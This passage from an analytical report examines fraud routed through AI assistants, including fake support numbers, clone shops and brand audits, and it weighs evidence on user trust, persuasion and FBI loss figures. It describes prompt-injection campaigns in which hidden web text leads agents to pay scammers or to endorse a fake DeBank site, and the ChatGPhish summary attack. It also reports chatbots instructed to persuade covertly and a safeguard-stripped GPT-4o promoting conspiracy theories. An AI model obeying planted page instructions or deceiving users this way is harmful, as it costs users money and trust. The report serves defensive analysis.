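Netcraft, an internet security company, ran a similar test with login pages. Its researchers asked chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, and 34% of the web addresses in the answers didn't belong to the brand, according to Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages*. Of all the addresses, 5% belonged to unrelated, legitimate businesses and 29% were unregistered, parked or had no active content, so none of the wrong addresses in the test was a working phishing page. However,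 a criminal could predict which unused address a model will give, register it and wait for the model to repeat its mistake. This attack wouldn't require any planted text.

### Fake shops

Fraudsters more often copy an existing retailer than trade under a new name, as the invented shop Brindlemoor Tools does in earlier examples. *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, an announcement by the British consumer-protection body National Trading Standards and the scam-checking service Ask Silver, lists web addresses that imitate the retailers Dunelm and Russell & Bromley. AI search results recommended such clones, which take payment for goods that never arrive.

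National Trading Standards says the sites get "hundreds of visitors per day" through AI recommendations, but its announcement doesn't include how the visits were measured or how many visitors bought anything. If a site had 300 such visitors a day and 2% of them paid, the share invented earlier for Brindlemoor, it would take money from six people a day. That would be a profitable fraud, but the 2% is a guess and nobody has published the real number of orders.

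National Trading Standards says that criminals are "poisoning" the models and cites the training-data experiment by Souly and colleagues, which didn't involve search results or recommendations. The announcement contains no evidence that the fraudsters put anything into a model's training data. They may only have put a convincing website online.

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, has published a test of how often AI answers include risky sites. In September 2026 it asked Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, as Antipov reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

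That 9% includes answers that warned against the site. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all the answers therefore recommended a risky site (0.09 × 0.57), which is the figure closest to adoption. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site.

Podqi's "risky" category is also broader than fraud. It includes shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. Nobody can use an abandoned address to take money until someone buys it, and a shopper who pays for counterfeit shoes may still receive them. The published accounts don't break the 9% down by type.

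The details suggest that the assistants retrieved or invented many of these sites without being manipulated. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, and the assistants sometimes invented a regional shop for brands that have none. Risky addresses appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Both findings would be expected where few genuine pages exist. In one example, Perplexity described an unconnected site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. The site's owner may have planted that claim, or Perplexity may have added it, much as models in the FORGE experiment invented praise for fake brands.

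To show manipulation, an investigator would have to find material that the shop's owner had published to influence assistants, such as reviews on other sites, and then test whether assistants stopped recommending the shop without it. Comparing the recommendations with ordinary search results would also help. If a search engine showed the same shops just as often, the assistant would have endorsed them without increasing their exposure. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, points out that people can also manipulate traditional search engines, but the accounts of Podqi's test include no comparison with search results.

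This distinction makes no difference to a shopper who loses money, but it matters for defences because a clone's text can be an exact copy of an honest retailer's. A filter that looks for pushy writing, such as SCI-Defense, would find nothing on the clone that isn't also on the real site. Comparing the clone's web address with a list of the brand's genuine addresses would work much better.

The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds. The companies may have improved their filters, or some of the sites may have gone offline. Google and OpenAI told reporters they were still working on accuracy and protection against deceptive sites, while Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests. Antipov says Podqi wrote the questions itself and has no data on how many people clicked or lost money.

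In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, technology journalist Amanda Caswell describes buying a swimsuit and shorts at half price from what she took to be a popular brand's official website. When nothing arrived, she contacted the real company and learned that it had never received her order. Unlike Rivlin, she reports no refund.

Caswell doesn't reproduce ChatGPT's answer, so readers can't tell whether it called the site official or only linked to it. The article is also a little inconsistent, since it later calls the store legitimate, perhaps meaning the brand. She attributes the problem largely to the web rather than to AI, because anyone could find the fake shop. OpenAI responded that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had acted on those it had identified.

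### Agents that can pay

Rivlin and Caswell made their payments themselves, but an AI agent with access to a card or cryptocurrency wallet can pay without asking, so a person loses the last chance to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns that used hidden instructions to target such agents.

The first campaign's website poses as documentation for a programming library, which an agent might look up while fixing code. Text hidden from human readers presents a $3 developer licence as the way to clear an error. Similar claims appear in the page's metadata, which search engines and agents may treat as reliable. Whoever pays, by card or in cryptocurrency, gets a fake licence key. Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same source that link to similar sites.

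To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 models, using no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had set no spending limit, because it wanted to measure the greatest possible damage, and had told the agent to decide which tools to use. Requiring the owner to confirm each purchase would add another obstacle to the attack.

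The report omits the number of tests per model. A model that pays one time in five would pass a single test 80% of the time, so some of the other 22 may be less safe than they appear. The test also had no control page without the hidden text. Human visitors see the same payment options, so an agent trying to get a library working might have fallen for an ordinary scam and paid for the licence without the hidden instructions.

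The second campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and includes hidden text instructing models to treat the copy as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the other sources didn't include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake page alone. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also gave them the real site, which supports the idea of checking shops and phone numbers against a trusted list.

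The payments in Zscaler's tests took place in a sandbox, although Zscaler concludes that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet has received money, which is the nearest thing to evidence of a loss. However, the sums were larger than the price on the website, and Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks. Card payments would leave no public trace, so the campaign may have had victims whom outsiders could not detect.

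A test of shopping agents found a much higher rate of payment. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs. Claude Opus never bought it. If every model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. Some of the gap between the two tests may exist because shopping agents are meant to buy things, whereas Zscaler's agent was meant to help with code. Neither test involved a crime against a real customer.

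### Phishing links inside a summary

Researchers at the security company Permiso demonstrated an attack they call ChatGPhish, which also exploits people's trust in an AI assistant. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), they hid instructions in a web page and had ChatGPT summarise it. The summary could contain the attacker's links, a fake security warning or a QR code, all in ChatGPT's usual formatting. A reader might mistake the warning for a message from OpenAI.

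This attack is harder to spread than a scam number that turns up in searches, because the user first has to ask for a summary of the attacker's page. But if ChatGPT then loads an image from the attacker's server, the request can reveal the user's IP address and browser even if the user clicks nothing. Scanning the QR code would move the user to a phone, which security software on an office computer doesn't protect.

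The article uses terms that suggest a live campaign, such as "threat actors" and a "weaponized" platform, but its evidence is a demonstration and includes no victim. OpenAI answered Permiso's first report with "Not Reproducible", the same response the Dark Sourcery researchers received. The software that displays the answer could block images, or show links as plain text, when they come from a page the user asked to have summarised. This fix wouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

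### How far each case goes

The cases can now be graded by the four things listed at the start:

| Case | Planted material | Appearance in an answer | Contact | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates and British Airways numbers | Found | In Aurascape's own tests | None reported | None reported |
| Dark Sourcery | Found, for 374 brands | In some cases, no rate | Described only in general | Overcharging, no named victim |
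| Alex Rivlin's cruise | Number found on a forum | By his account; reporter confirmed it for other lines | Phone call | Charges, later reversed |
| Swiggy Instamart | Not reported | By the customer's account | Phone call | None reported |
| British clone shops | The shops themselves | Yes, no rate | "Hundreds of visitors per day" | No named victim |
| Podqi's 151 brands | Risky sites, some inactive | About 9% of 6,795 answers | Not measured | Not measured |
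| Amanda Caswell's swimsuit | The shop itself | By her account | Order | $150 |
| Fake $3 licence | Found | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox | None known | None linked to it |
| ChatGPhish | Made by researchers | In a demonstration | None | None |

Rivlin and Caswell are the only named people in the table who paid a fraudster. Both were well placed to attract attention, since Caswell writes for a technology site and Rivlin posted a video about his experience that Blumenthal happened to see. Victims without a platform are much less likely to appear in a case report, especially if they lost a small amount or can't remember where they found the number, so the count of named victims is a very poor guide to how many exist.

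Most of the investigators also have something to sell. Aurascape, ZeroFox, Zscaler and Permiso are security companies, Podqi sells brand protection, and Graphika ends its report by offering a demonstration of its monitoring platform. Ask Silver's checker is free, but the service benefits when people worry about fake shops. The phone numbers and websites they found are real, but these interests affect which results reach the public, because cases where an assistant gives the right number attract little attention.

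The larger problem is that the case reports generally omit how many questions were asked, so readers can't tell whether three scam phone numbers came from 10 questions or 10,000. Podqi and Seer Interactive did publish the number of answers or questions, but they chose the questions themselves.

For phone scams, the AI companies could work out a better figure without revealing anything about individual users. Once investigators have confirmed that a number belongs to a scammer, Google and OpenAI could easily search their answers for it and count how many contained it. They could also count how many people asked for the impersonated company's number in the same period. They could start with Rivlin's number, because both companies' systems are known to have given it out.

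## What people do with AI answers, and what loss figures count

A false answer does no harm until someone believes it or acts on it. The share of people who do so is b in the formula from the first section. Case reports can't be used to estimate b because they leave out everyone who saw the same answer and ignored it. Surveys, experiments and official loss figures each provide some of the missing information.

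### How many people get answers from AI

*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, a press release from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults. In the survey, 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% said they trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, or about 24% of all respondents. Among frequent users, 65% said they did. One in six respondents said they relied on AI for financial advice.

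Many others see AI answers without choosing to. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes a survey in which 65% of US adults said they came across such summaries at least sometimes. Summaries appear much more often for queries phrased as questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

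How often Google shows an AI answer also depends on the subject of the query. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries. AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries, 5% of shopping queries and 4% of searches for a particular website. At that time, someone looking for a cheap drill would rarely have seen an AI answer on Google, whatever Brindlemoor's owner had planted. Google has expanded the feature since then, so the shopping figure is probably out of date.

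### How many people check

Press reports have repeated a claim that 92% of users accept AI answers without checking them, but the figure should not be used. *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a web page that repeats the claim, attributes it to an unnamed report from 2025. The most likely origin is a survey of about 1,000 US web users by the marketing firm Exploding Topics, described in *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025). In that survey, 7.71% said they always followed the links in AI Overviews, which leaves about 92% who did not. Nobody has documented this connection, but if it is right, the claim badly misrepresents the survey, because it counts everyone who doesn't always click the links as never checking, including the 11% who said they usually click.

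Other surveys give much lower figures for people who don't check, although each one asks something different. More than 40% of Martin's respondents said they rarely or never clicked. F-Secure, a security company, surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK for *AI chatbots* (2026), and 35.5% of users said they rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos study for a publishers' association in which one in four British ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The association has an interest in the subject because publishers lose money when readers don't click.

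Browsing records show far less clicking than people report. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. They clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to results pages that had an overview. They clicked any search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. The 1% is a share of visits, not of people, and many searches are too trivial to check. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the 19% in Martin's survey who said they always or usually click, unless people overestimate how often they do.

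Clicking the source is also a weak test for planted content, because a planted page will support the false claim. Clicking could help a careful reader catch a different problem, a claim that the cited page doesn't support.

### When checking is easy

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people catch a chatbot's wrong answers when they are free to consult any source. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and the researchers had made three of the six answers wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

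People accepted wrong answers. Some participants checked every time and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a friendly style. The reward of £0.10 per question gave participants little reason to be careful, so they might check more before a large purchase, such as a cruise.

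Consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. This association may not hold for planted content, because a second assistant could easily retrieve the same false page. Web search can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, in which it made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

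What an assistant displays next to its answer can help or hurt people's ability to judge that answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave people different aids for judging the output of an AI tool that extracts data from documents. People judged the output about as well with the relevant source passage as with the full text, and they did it faster. They were also fast with an explanation written by a language model, but they missed more errors.

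### Citations and warnings

Li and Aral also ran the largest experiment on trust in AI search. They showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but random assignment determined what came with it. Participants then rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability and three similar qualities, and the average was the trust score. Compared with the plain AI answer:

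| What the researchers added or changed | Change in trust, on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.091 |
| Colours showing which statements other web pages support or contradict | −0.157 |
| A general explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Presenting the text as an ordinary search result | +0.043 (did not survive one of the checks) |

In another test, the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Participants trusted an answer more because it had links, whether or not all the links worked. A link to an attacker's page would work, so it should raise trust at least as much.

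All these effects are small, and trust ratings are only an indirect measure of what people do. The coloured warnings lowered trust in answers that were mostly correct, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings help people reject false answers in particular.

AI answers can also influence people who have little trust in them. In the *First Impressions* (2026) experiment, participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it first. If this holds more widely, surveys that ask people whether they trust AI will understate how much it affects them.

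### Can a false answer change a belief or a purchase?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured changes in belief directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive, raising belief by 11.9 points.

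In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. But most victims of a planted page would never receive a correction, because nobody would know they had seen it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

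The chatbot in these conversations made about 35 claims on average, all aimed at one person. A search answer that repeats one planted sentence has much less opportunity to persuade, so 13.6 points is probably too high for most manipulated answers on political subjects. A phone number is different because the person asking for it has no earlier belief for the answer to overcome.

The style of an answer also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate claims before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, while very confident ones were less likely to make people switch sides. In the live test with the invented paperweight company, chatbots also repeated the detailed false stories, so inventing specifics may help an attacker both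 to get a false story repeated and to get people to believe it.

For purchases, the best evidence is from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models:

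| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

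Choosing at random would have given 20%. The difference between the first two rows could be chance, so moving the books from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself. The large increase came when the model was used to argue for the books. The warning and labels did not significantly change this increase.

The 61.2% can't be used as b, because every participant had to choose a book without paying for it, whereas a shopper can decide not to buy. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 instead of the book, most participants took the dollar.

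No outside attacker altered an answer in any of these experiments. Yazan and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves, Li and Aral changed the links and labels but not the text, and the chatbots in the last two studies followed the researchers' instructions. The book experiment most resembles an operator selling influence over its own assistant. An attacker who plants a page can't instruct the model to persuade anyone, but the fooled models in the FORGE experiment invented praise for fake brands without being instructed to. This suggests that a manipulated recommendation is somewhere between the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one in how persuasive it is.

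### What the FBI's $893 million counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even without evidence that the criminal used AI or that AI caused the loss. For example, a complaint about a fake investment in an AI company would count even if the scammer didn't use AI.

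The category also misses cases, since victims can't mention AI that they didn't notice. The FBI makes this point about investment scams. These are the AI-related figures for the largest types of loss, along with non-delivery, which would include most fake shops:

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million |
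| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 609 | $3.7 million | $503 million |
| All types in the report | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million |

The FBI's full breakdown by type adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

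In the FBI's examples, criminals use AI to deceive the victim directly. They clone a relative's voice, make videos of celebrities endorsing an investment, or generate scripts and profiles for romance scams. None of the examples involves a victim's own AI assistant repeating something a criminal planted.

Such a case could still be counted in the total. Someone who called a false airline number from an AI Overview would probably file a complaint about fake customer support, which would get the AI label if they mentioned the AI answer. A person who wrote "I found the number on Google" would be counted only under customer support. Even if every AI-related complaint about fake support or non-delivery came from a manipulated answer, the losses would be $23.2 million, or 2.6% of the AI-related total. Many of those complaints must concern something else, such as cloned voices. Losses from manipulated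 answers could still be higher, because some victims don't report the crime or don't know that AI was involved.

The FBI did not use the AI label in its figures for 2023 and 2024, so the $893 million doesn't show a trend. News reports that cite it as the cost of AI fraud apply it more broadly than its definition allows, and it can't be used to estimate the cost of manipulated answers.

Consumer bodies outside the US have published warnings on this subject, but without loss figures. Britain's National Trading Standards counted visits to clone shops, not payments. *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes people losing money after trusting fake support numbers, but its AI-generated summary gives no amount.

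### The argument that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The web already holds far more falsehood than anyone reads, so making it easier to produce adds little. Most people see very little misinformation, and most of the reading is done by a small group who look for it because it suits their views. More convincing fakes wouldn't change much, since that group already accepts crude ones. Messages tailored to individuals are hard to deliver and have small effects.

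The part about exposure fits the audits of state propaganda, in which chatbots cited the Pravda network mainly when answering questions that few people are likely to ask. The results from Costello and colleagues only partly support a related view they mention, that people aren't gullible and respond more to strong arguments than weak ones. Once participants were talking to a chatbot, false arguments changed their views about as much as true ones on average, although very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory.

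The point about demand for misinformation applies less well to AI answers that people asked for. A traveller who asks for an airline's phone number wants the real one, but a scammer supplies a false one. Everyone who asks the question is then at risk, including people who would never visit a conspiracy website.

Fraud also needs far fewer successes than propaganda. A false story that persuades 50 people has no effect on an election, but if 50 people each paid a fake agent $768, the sum Alex Rivlin agreed to, the scammer would collect $38,400. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is strong on public debate, which was their subject, but it is much less reassuring about fake support lines.

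### Extra fraud or the same fraud by another route

A victim who got a scam number from an AI answer might have found the same number through ordinary search. If so, the fraud has moved and nobody extra has lost money. Let N be the number of people looking for a company's phone number, p_AI the share who would end up paying a scammer if they asked an assistant, and p_search the share who would do so if they used ordinary search:

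**added victims = N × (p_AI − p_search)**

Suppose that 10,000 people want an airline's number and that 0.4% of them would pay a scammer after an ordinary search. All the rates here are invented:

| Share who pay a scammer after asking an assistant | Victims with AI | Victims with ordinary search | Added victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 40 | −10 |

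In the last row, AI answers have reduced fraud, but a journalist could still find 30 people who lost money because of an AI answer. Case reports can't show which of these three situations is the real one.

A lot of the harm from AI answers would probably have happened through ordinary search anyway. Scammers were planting fake support numbers long before chatbots existed. Which? found that ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to tax-refund companies notorious for high fees alongside the free government service. It had earlier found ads for similar firms, which offered US visa services, around ordinary search results. In the comparison by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots challenged false political claims more often than search engines did.

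The main reason to expect extra fraud is that an assistant may give only one phone number. Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Fake Phone Number Scams in AI Overviews* points out that a fake number in ordinary search results appeared alongside others. A traveller who sees the airline's own site just above it has a chance to notice the conflict. The book experiment suggests that the format matters less than what the model adds, since a neutral chatbot sold hardly more sponsored books than a search page. But an answer that labels a scam number as the official hotline isn't neutral.

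The FBI's figures for older Americans don't show whether AI answers have increased losses to fake support lines. People aged 60 and over reported losing $590 million to fake technical and customer support in 2023, $982 million in 2024 and $1,041 million in 2025. Losses grew by 67% in the first year and 6% in the second, while AI answers were spreading. Complaints fell by 5% and then rose by 27%. The category includes cases where the scammer contacted the victim first, and the report breaks losses down by age, state and payment method but not by where the victim found the phone number. Even if many more victims found the number in AI answers instead of search results, these totals could stay the same.
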